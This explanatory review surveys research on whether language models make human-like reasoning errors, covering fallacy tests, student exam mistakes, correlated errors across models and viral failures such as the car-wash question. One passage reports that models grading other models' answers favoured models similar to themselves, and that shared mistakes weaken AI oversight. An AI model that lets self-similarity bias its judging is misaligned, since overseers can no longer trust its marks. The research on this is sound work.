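The study found no trend in the number of fallacies as models improve, but 38 models are too few to rule out a modest rise or fall. The evidence for a trend in the share is not overwhelming either. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up in about 2.6% of such studies.

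Richardson and colleagues checked whether the result depended on Chatbot Arena, which measures what people prefer rather than how well a model reasons. Fallacy rate also rose with training compute among the 19 models with compute estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.489. Fallacy rate was significantly correlated with the average score on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks, but they could compare only nine models this way.

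These checks make it less likely that the trend is a quirk of the ratings. But they reuse the same answers from some of the same models, scored in the same way, so they are not independent replications. When the models were compared by compute, the relationship appeared in their rank order but was not clearly linear.

The selection of models and the test conditions could also have affected the trend. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models then available, because more than 20% of its answers could not be parsed. Removing a model at the end of the range can noticeably change a weak correlation. They also excluded individual answers from other models that could not be parsed. If complicated answers were harder to parse, the scores would overrepresent simple ones.

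Reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens to think, and the published example prompts tell the model to answer immediately. This may be a fair way to compare models, but it limits the reasoning that, according to the theory, should remove fallacies. The study's models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in newer reasoning models, especially when they have much longer to think.

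### What counts as a human-like answer

No people answered the 383 problems, so the theory's predictions were used in place of human answers. There is good evidence that people commit some of the simpler fallacies. In a problem much like the one about the ace and queen, 60% of people accepted the predicted wrong conclusion, according to unpublished data that Richardson and colleagues cite. But some of the generated problems are far more complicated or stranger than anything in the classic experiments.

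Many people would probably notice that the first premise about moon 2 gives no information, and some might then read the second more carefully. Another problem has five premises about fictional materials such as voidite and darkonium. Giving people a sample of the problems would show whether the theory predicts their answers to these problems too.

The darkonium problem also shows that a model can reach the predicted conclusion for reasons that have little to do with the theory. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini concluded that darkonium is not radioactive, which matched part of the prediction. In its explanation, it treated one half of an "or" premise as necessarily true and found that this half contradicted another premise. It then declared the whole "or" premise false but kept the part about darkonium. This is confused reasoning rather than a case of dropping an alternative too early. Phi-3-mini wrote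 the explanation after its answer, so we can't be sure it reached the answer this way, but the match alone doesn't show that it reasoned like a person.

The scoring matters as well, because a model that always answered "nothing follows" would apparently get every problem right. The prompt included the possibility that nothing followed. When Google's Gemma 2 9B replied to one problem that it could not conclude anything, GPT-4.1-mini translated this into an empty statement, which follows from any premises. The study presents the reply as one that avoided the fallacy, and it counts a fallacy as avoided only if the new answer is logically correct.

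A model would also get credit for repeating a premise, since every premise follows from itself. Accuracy on these problems therefore partly measures caution. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about 100 problems. One outputs "nothing follows" every time and gets all 100 right. The other gives a definite conclusion each time and gets most of them wrong, although it understands the problems just as well. This may help explain why accuracy didn't rise with the models' ratings.

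A habit of giving definite answers could also raise the fallacy rate. The program kept only problems for which the theory predicts a definite conclusion, with no "or" in it, so a wrong answer that is short and definite has a reasonable chance of matching the prediction. In the problem about moon 2, there are four such statements: that the moon is visible, that it isn't, that the asteroid is visible, and that it isn't. None of them follows, and one is the predicted fallacy, so a model that picked among them at random would commit the fallacy 25% of the time.

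A model that picked the statement mentioned most often would match the prediction every time, because "moon 2 is visible" appears in both premises. Language models tend to repeat text from their prompts, so a model could do this without reasoning about alternatives. The match by itself would therefore not show that models and people share the process Koralus describes, though he might reply that people are drawn to repeated statements too, and that the theory explains why.

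The prompts also pushed models towards definite answers by asking for a succinct reply beginning "From the premises, we can conclude that". Stronger models usually follow such instructions better, so their wrong answers may be short and clear, while a weaker model's are more often garbled and match no human fallacy. That could raise the fallacy rate of stronger models even if they were no more prone to human fallacies.

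The published results don't show that this accounts for the trend. One test would be to generate random wrong conclusions of the same length and form as each model's answers, and see how often they match the theory. If stronger models still matched it more often than their own random baselines, the trend would be better evidence of human-like reasoning. It would also help to report how often each model said that nothing follows. On the syllogisms Eisape and colleagues used, people were reluctant to give that answer and models almost never did, so a preference for definite conclusions may itself be a human-like tendency, though a much broader one than the fallacies the theory describes.

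### Reversing the premises

Changing the order of the premises tests models in a way that depends less on how definite their answers are. If you first learn that the hand contains an ace, you have only one alternative to consider, so you have none to drop. When you then learn that it contains an ace and a queen or else a king and a jack, both alternatives remain possible. People commit the fallacy less often in this order, as the theory predicts.

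Koralus and Wang-Maścianica saw the same effect in GPT-4 on a problem of this kind. Richardson and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale by reversing the premises of their generated problems. The share of fallacies that became correct answers ranged from 20% to 88%, and by their test the reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

Their published example is less convincing than these totals. Gemma 2 9B received these premises:

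- Either reality warping moves matter, or precognition bends space.
- Either reality warping moves matter, or it doesn't.

Gemma wrongly concluded that reality warping causes matter to move. When the premises were reversed, it drew no conclusion. But the reversed problem was also about a different subject, bioengineered organisms instead of psychic powers.

The theory also predicts the same fallacy in both orders here. The reversed version has the same logical form as the problem about moon 2, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed the predicted fallacy. When Gemma avoided it, its answer changed in a way the theory did not predict. If many of the 383 problems are like this one, the results show that order affects models' answers, but not that it does so for the reason the theory gives.

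The statistical test may also have exaggerated the effect. The study describes a fallacy as blocked when reversal turns it into a correct answer. For GPT-4.5, the reported figures match a fall from 25 fallacies to 8 among the 383 problems, with 17 (68%) blocked. By that description, the 8 are the original fallacies that remained, and they exclude any new ones that reversal caused. The count could then only stay the same or fall, even if reversal created as many fallacies as it removed.

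Some answers would also change if a model were given the same problem twice. A fairer test would repeat the problems in their original order, count the fallacies that appear as well as those that disappear, and compare the results with those from the reversed order. The effect might well remain, since it is large in many models and people show it too, but the published percentages probably overstate it.

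By a rough estimate from the same figures, Mistral Large committed about 125 fallacies, while GPT-4.5, which had a much higher rating, committed only about 25. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model near the bottom of the ratings, also committed about 25.

The figures for o1-mini, a reasoning model with the sixth-highest rating, imply that it committed only two of the fallacies that the theory predicts, even with a limit on how long it could think. It may have reasoned its way past the others or answered more cautiously than the other models. Either way, a model can rank near the top and commit almost none of these fallacies.

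## Comparing wrong answers with people's, question by question

A theory of human reasoning can substitute for human answers only to the extent that its predictions are right. Researchers can instead give people and models the same questions and measure how much their errors overlap. They can also measure how much people agree with each other, which matters because two people often make different mistakes too.

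### Soup, coffee and stew

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short prompts about everyday causes and effects. Each prompt has a blank in place of either the cause or the outcome, and the task is to pick the likelier of two ways to fill it. The researchers recruited 142 participants online, who each answered 55 prompts, and 46 models answered all 433.

People averaged 71%, but their accuracy varied a lot between the 11 categories of prompt. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed something, as when Ali pours water into a cup and the cup gets wet, but only 79% of the time when it didn't, as when Ali fills the sink while an empty glass stands on the table.

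Gemma-4-12b matched people best, but its correlation of 0.89 with them is based on only 22 averages, one for each category and position of the blank. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of single questions, which tends to raise correlations. Across another 96 prompts, in which only a noun changed within each scenario, the model's correlation with people was 0.40. It therefore predicts which kinds of question people find hard much better than it predicts which particular questions they miss.

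DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate but matched people less well. Still, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on questions that people more often got wrong, even within the same category. Questions that are hard for people may take a strong model more work, even when it gets them right.

In one prompt, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", but people often chose "warmer". When the prompt stated that the soup got colder and left its location blank, they were very good at choosing the table over the stove. They evidently know that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but they don't always use that knowledge. In the set with changed nouns, 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for stew.

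Studdiford and Lupyan see this as pattern matching, since stew and a stove together suggest heating. But the prompt may be ambiguous. It doesn't say that the stew was hot to begin with, and people rarely mention a stove in a story unless it matters, so a reader could reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. There is also some reason to doubt the intended answer when over 99% of people reject it.

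The researchers acknowledge some ambiguity but point out that they asked only which filling was more probable. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because "warmer" is more probable if Ali means to heat the stew. Other prompts don't have this ambiguity. For example, a city north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around.

To find out whether people were just being careless, Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group some questions twice. They give the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Accuracy on the first and second attempts had a correlation of 0.60. They estimated that the odds of a wrong answer on the second attempt were 3.84 times as high if the person had first got the question wrong rather than right. This estimate requires repeating some questions that people first got right, but they describe repeating only those that people got wrong.

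The retest is good evidence against guessing, but it doesn't rule out ambiguity. Someone who assumes that Ali will heat the stew will probably answer "warmer" both times, for a sensible reason. A model that answers "warmer" on such prompts does resemble people, but it may share their reading of the story rather than a mistake.

Participants recruited online might also have used a language model, which would make people and models look alike. The researchers, who collected the answers in January 2025, looked for a separate cluster of participants who answered like a model and found none.

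### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for what inside the models produces the likeness. They studied attention heads, components that pass information between the tokens of a text. They changed each prompt in two ways, one that kept the right answer the same (such as replacing "painting" with "mountain") and one that changed it (such as replacing "north" with "south").

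They then ran a model on the original prompt but replaced one head's activity with its activity from a changed prompt, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two fillings. They counted the head as content-sensitive if changing the noun had more effect through it than changing the relation did, and as abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation had more effect.

Finally, they switched heads off by setting their output to zero, starting with the most sensitive. In gemma-4-12b, switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly worsened the match with people. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads worsened it less than switching off heads at random. Across the 15 models tested this way, the content-sensitive heads again mattered most.

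Switching off the content-sensitive heads can show whether they cause the likeness to people's answers, which a correlation could not. The main alternative explanation is that switching them off damages the model generally, so that its answers no longer resemble people's. Across the 15 models, accuracy fell further without the content-sensitive heads than without random ones, which is consistent with that explanation. In gemma-4-12b, however, accuracy held up better without the content-sensitive heads than without random ones, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for that model. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, whose output feeds into all the later ones, so switching off random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

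The researchers could not do this with GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not release the model's internals, so it is still unclear why the more accurate models avoid people's mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that these models' representations are more abstract. They think it more likely that the models have learned, perhaps later in training, to form abstractions that suit the task.

### Students' most common mistakes

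Exam questions with four options are more informative than these two-option prompts because each has three wrong answers to choose from. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 such questions from three educational platforms, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them got it right. The models were from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

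The researchers first compared the probability a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. When the model saw all the options together, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37, depending on the model. When it rated the text of each answer separately, the correlation was 0.13 to 0.18. Much of the similarity therefore seems to depend on the model seeing the options together, as students do.

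When the smallest Qwen model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time. Larger models did so up to 59% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would give 33%. A model with over a hundred times as many parameters was therefore only slightly closer to the students in its choice of wrong answers.

But the number of errors matching those of students fell as models grew. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors, of which about 920 matched the most common student error. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters made 1,078 errors, of which a larger share (55.9%) but a smaller number (about 600) matched.

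Liu and colleagues also calculated an alignment score for each error:

alignment = share of students who chose the model's wrong option / share who chose the most common wrong option

Suppose 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all wrong answers. A model that chooses C scores 20/30, or 0.67. In this example, a model that picked a wrong option at random would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.5)/3 = 0.72, close to the 0.76 that the smallest Qwen model averaged. The comparison between 51.6% and 33% is easier to interpret.

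Even that comparison may overstate the likeness, because good test writers base wrong options on mistakes that students make. A model has to choose among these options, so it can't give an answer that would never occur to a student. On the other hand, noise would hide some of the real agreement, because the students' most common wrong answer is sometimes uncertain. If 50 students answered a question and 6% got it wrong, the most common wrong answer depends on three students. The models all date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

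### Equally accurate on different questions

People and models can also reach the same score by getting different questions right. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people with AI agents, which are models that can use tools over several steps. Both used the same search engine to answer questions from a collection of 800 PDF documents. To find Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019, for example, they had to find two reports and combine their figures, because no single report covers all those years.

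People and Gemini 3 Pro, the best agent, both answered 82.2% of the test questions correctly. People alone solved 54 questions, and Gemini alone solved 53. Error consistency between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go, but people and Gemini were equally accurate, so that limit doesn't explain their low figure.

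The errors also had different causes. Of the questions that only people missed, 64% were failures of comprehension, which the researchers attributed to people paying less attention when tired. For example, people overlooked a "not" or mistook the person who signed a document for the person who approved it. Gemini found the wrong document in 43% of its errors and misread the right page in another 43%. When people were given the right pages, they answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, so they seldom misread a page when they didn't also have to search for it.

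A kappa of 0.24 still means more overlap than chance. Judging from the reported scores, people and Gemini missed the same 35 or so of the 500 test questions, about twice as many as if their errors had been unrelated. It is also unclear how well two people would agree on this task. In Geirhos and colleagues' study of image recognition, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. If two people searching these documents agreed no more than that, Gemini's agreement with people would be fairly close to people's agreement with each other.

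The choice of questions probably widened the gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people. The researchers reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that no model could solve at the time. Models agree with each other on questions they all fail, but people, who played no part in that selection, may well get some of them right.

This kappa and the correlation of 0.89 for gemma-4-12b are not directly comparable. The correlation uses averages over many people and many questions, so one person's slip hardly affects it. Kappa uses individual right and wrong answers, so it is affected by slips nobody could predict, such as a tired person misreading a page.

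### Models that make the same mistakes

Models also agree with each other on much larger tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's HELM project. The table shows how often two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer, averaged over all pairs of models.

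| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The expected rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for the factors they could measure. Their results for HELM imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

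Some models may be more closely related than they appear. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Pairs like this raise the average agreement without showing that independently trained models converge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, except that two models agree only if they choose the same option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If every question has n options,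 expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give the right answer. The second term is the chance that two unrelated models make the same mistake.

Suppose two models, both always certain, miss the same 40 of 100 four-option questions, but choose the same wrong option on only 20. Their error consistency is 1, because they are right and wrong on the same questions. For CAPA, observed agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. CAPA is therefore (0.80 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.66.

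Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable. This matters because developers often use one model to mark another's answers, and a model that would have made the same mistake is less likely to notice it. When nine models marked free-text answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

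Question difficulty could explain part of both trends, since CAPA adjusts for each model's average accuracy but not for some questions being harder than others.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results. On three tests of everyday inference from short texts, all 32 models disagreed with the human reference answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions. Unrelated errors would be expected to produce far fewer than one such question on each test. The researchers point out that differences in question difficulty can also produce this pattern. The reference answer may also sometimes be wrong.

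### Confident and wrong together

People often take agreement among answers as a sign that they are right, whether the answers come from several models or from one model asked several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 models. In the main study, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 50 answers to each question they were assigned. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

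Ding then gave many of the same GPQA questions to three Claude models and looked at the ones that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. Two models can choose the same wrong answer just because they favour certain positions in the list. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. The expected rates in the table allow for these preferences by shuffling each model's wrong letters between questions while keeping its overall mix of letters the same.

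| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The results were statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (p = 0.07). These were confident errors, since each model usually repeated the shared wrong answer when asked again. But the comparison covers only 46 questions, and Ding calls it exploratory. All four models missed six of the questions, and some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. A few bad questions could account for much of the agreement.

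### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

None of this shows that the mistakes models share are the ones people tend to make. Suppose that half of the people who miss a question choose B, 30% choose C and 20% choose D. Two of these people picked at random will give the same answer 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). If every model that misses the question chooses D, the models always agree with each other but match one of these people only 20% of the time.

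If the models all choose B instead, they match a person 50% of the time, which is more often than another person would. But as a group they are unlike people, because none of them chooses C or D. A researcher who sees only the models' answers can't tell how human-like either group's mistake is.

Shared training text could lead models to make the same mistakes as people or different ones. Models can learn human misconceptions from it, but it probably also led them to invent tricks in the altered riddles, a mistake most people avoided.

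Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same scale, though for choices with no right answer. They work for Glasp, whose users highlight passages in web pages. They took 120 pages that many people had highlighted for their own purposes and asked 18 models to rank each page's sentences by importance. They then compared selections of equal size, one fifth of the page for each reader or model.

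On a typical page of 70 sentences, each choice contained 14. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Part of the overlap arises because readers and models both favour certain positions and lengths. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap they would expect from position and length alone, and divided the rest by the number of sentences chosen:

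| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 |
| Any two models (median) | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |

Newer models agreed more with each other. Excess agreement was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. Agreement with readers rose almost as fast, but only to the level that readers reach with each other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an excess agreement of 0.047 with readers, which is not reliably different from the 0.040 between readers. In an earlier version of the paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe had concluded that more capable models agree more with each other but not with people, but they had not yet measured agreement with readers.

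Some of the agreement among models probably comes from the set-up. All the models received the same instruction, while the readers had no common task and might have agreed more if they had one. The researchers also used each model's top-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected the models' sentences the same way as the readers', the gap halved to 0.082.

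The same comparison is possible for errors. Liu and colleagues' data include the share of students who chose each wrong option, which is enough to calculate how often two students who both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. Comparing that rate with the rates for two models and for a model and a student would show whether models' mistakes are closer to students' or to each other's.

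## Failures the public found in deployed chatbots

Ordinary users found some of the best-known mistakes that chatbots make. In February 2026, one of their questions spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive?

The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there too. The question doesn't state this requirement but does give the distance, and walking is the tempting wrong answer because most people would walk 50 metres.

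*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post of 15 February in which four chatbots all recommended walking. But two days earlier, the Taiwanese news site ETtoday had reported that a screenshot of ChatGPT giving this advice was already famous. When a Taiwanese influencer tried the question, ChatGPT again recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the alternative was to wash the car by telekinesis. Some users said ChatGPT had answered them correctly.

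### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service, ran a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose "drive" on the first attempt. Over ten further attempts, five models were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right.

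The models were right in 106 of the 530 repeat runs, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% on the first attempt. One run per model was therefore a good guide to the accuracy of the whole group but a poor guide to that of individual models. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, passed the first time and then failed all ten repeats. In its first answer, it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It made the same argument in every repeat but recommended walking.

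The survey company Rapidata gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 28.5% of them chose to walk, the wrong answer. People still did much better than most of the 53 models. Wunderlich writes that they beat 48, but by his own scores they beat 46, since seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about the same as people.

The survey shows that the mistake is common among people. It doesn't show whether people and models make it for the same reason, because the published results don't include people's reasons for their choices. Some people may have tapped a button without reading the question, but that is unlikely to account for all the wrong answers. To produce 28.5% wrong answers that way, 57% of the 10,000 would have had to choose at random while everyone else answered correctly.

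"Walk" is also a sensible answer if the car is already at the car wash, and the question may imply that it is, since nobody with a dirty car at home needs to ask. Claude Opus 4.5's answer fits that reading, because it suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash. Most of the wrong answers don't fit it, because they praised walking for being quick and saving fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

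### Changing the prompt

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested the ambiguity more directly by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model never recommended driving when given the question alone. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt added that the user was at home with her car parked in the driveway. Uncertainty about where the car is can therefore explain only some of the errors.

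Another prompt told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, the task it wrote was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about getting the person there.

After each failure, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs that had used only the original question. Jo's follow-up was a leading question, but the result suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge and hadn't applied it. People who said that soup on a table would get warmer when someone turned on the stove made a similar mistake.

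Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models can mention the problem with a plan and still help with it. One of their 1,145 questions involves lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The model GLM-5.1 refused to go along with the impossible plan on 27% of the questions, and on another 44% it recognized the problem but helped anyway. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that had already fooled a model.

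Small changes in wording can remove the error. When Opper asked six models whether to walk to the car wash or "take my car", all six chose the car. Extra text can bring the error back. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up to Jo's study, reports 2026 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the written-steps instruction alone, the model was right in all 100 runs. With the same instruction inside a working product's long prompt, it was right in none of 20 runs with one version and six of 20 with another.

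### Thinking switched on and off

For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks tried a similar question on consumer chatbots between March and May 2026. His version said the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet (30 metres) away. The chatbots failed in 34 of 89 runs.

With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. This suggests a shared source, so they hardly count as four independent failures. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving.

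Thinking did not help every model. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 failed with thinking on or off. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. By May it was answering correctly.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay attributes most of the failures to smaller models and those with thinking switched off. His explanation fits the GPT results better than Opper's. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right in all ten of Opper's repeat runs, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right in only two.

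On his methods page, *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks says he counted the first reply in a fresh chat and recorded any later test as a separate run. Most people also take a chatbot's first reply, but one reply is weak evidence of how a setting performs. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT and passed in Microsoft Copilot, but the Copilot prompt also included instructions not to search and to use only its own reasoning, so either the product or the extra instructions may have made the difference.

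### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model might recommend driving without taking account of where the car needs to be. To test this, Li and colleagues asked seven openly available models about a car wash and a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured each model's preference as

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability the model gave each answer. A positive score favours walking. These are four of the models:

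| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Distance shouldn't affect the answer about the car wash. But in every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for the car wash and the coffee shop. Needing the car reduced that preference by a roughly constant amount, which wasn't enough to outweigh the effect of a short distance in six of the seven models. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it had only a slight preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

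The same model was right only once in Opper's ten repeat runs. Li and colleagues used different wording and read the model's probabilities directly, without letting it write any reasoning. Either difference could have changed the result.

They also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions to find out whether models were just choosing the more cautious option. In one pair, the first version is about a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the second about a lamp. A model that notices the weight should change its answer. The table shows how often models and people chose the cautious option, such as driving, in each version:

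| Respondent | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on a test with only the first version of each question, but the pairs show that it was sometimes cautious for no reason. The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. They dropped their own car wash question because it failed one of their checks, but they don't report which one.

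Questions in which something has to be at the destination were still the hardest. The ten models averaged 73% on them and at least 92% on every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on these questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%, so this weakness is no longer shared by all models.

Li and colleagues tried three prompts meant to improve reasoning on four of the models. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model significantly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by just 4 points. A prompt that makes a model recommend driving more often may do so even when the car isn't needed. Jo's 85% therefore does not show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still recommend walking to the car wash to buy a gift card.

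### Counting the letter r

In 2024, people often tried to catch out chatbots by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Most models answered two instead of three, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). Nothing in the question would lead a reader towards a wrong answer.

The difficulty comes partly from tokens. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) explains that GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each token, which doesn't show the letters inside. To count the r's correctly, it must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two of them, and then add those counts. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that not knowing the letters in just one token can make the total wrong.

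GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked it to list the letters, because each one then appeared separately in the text. The reasoning model o1-preview got the answer without this help, after about 22 seconds.

Tokens are probably not the whole explanation. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) forced models to process words as single letters and concluded that tokens did not cause the errors. GPT-4 could also spell nearly all of the 1,000 single-token words in McCoy and colleagues' test, so it seems to have had information about the letters in most words but not to have used it reliably to count them.

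### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Many models also claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The larger number is 9.9, since it equals 9.90. *Number Cookbook* (2024) likens the error to the slip of a careless student.

Tokens are a possible cause here too. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", so it compares 11 with 9. But a reader who sees every digit can make the same mistake, and children learning decimals often do. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Writing out the steps didn't help, because the model was applying the wrong rule. That rule is correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, and models have seen plenty of version numbers in training.

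The form of the prompt may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question with and without "Q:" in front of it. If those two characters change the answer, the way the model splits the numbers can't be the only cause, because the numbers are the same in both prompts.

A hurried person might well get this question wrong, but there seems to be no survey of how often people do, as there is for the car wash question. Someone who can see the letters is less likely to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Of the three errors, the car wash mistake has the best evidence of being human-like, and the letter-counting mistake has the weakest case.

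### What a screenshot can show

A genuine screenshot of a wrong answer proves that the error can happen, but not that it is common. If a model answers a question correctly 98% of the time and 10,000 people ask it, about 200 will get a wrong answer, and those are the answers people share. Screenshots often leave out which mode the chatbot was in and what the user had told it earlier.

Contamination also makes a correct answer to a famous question hard to interpret. In a later poll by Opper, 22 models still chose to walk to the car wash and 12 chose to drive. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving in a single run. Sonar Pro's answer to the reworded question mentioned the AI car wash test. Horrocks can't tell whether DeepSeek R1 improved between April and May because of his question or for an unrelated reason.

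An altered version, such as the one about the gift card, can help show whether a model has only memorized the answer. For letter counting, a tester can choose a less famous word than "strawberry".

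## Whether people can foresee and catch the errors

Anyone who relies on a language model has to decide which answers to check, and then has to recognize the wrong ones. The chance of catching an error is the product of the chances of doing each:

P(caught) = P(checked) × P(recognized when checked)

If models err like people, their errors may be easier for people to foresee but harder to catch. People know from experience where other people slip up, so they may check a model's work more carefully in the same places. But a checker who is prone to the same mistake may approve it. Someone who believes that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents will see nothing wrong when a model gives that answer.

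Suppose a reviewer checks 80% of the answers with familiar errors and recognizes half of the errors in them, but checks only 30% of the answers with strange errors and recognizes 90% of those. The reviewer catches 40% of the familiar errors and 27% of the strange ones. If the reviewer recognized only a quarter of the familiar errors in the checked answers, they would catch 20% of the familiar errors, a smaller share than of the strange ones. Without measurements, we therefore can't tell which kind of error reviewers catch more often.

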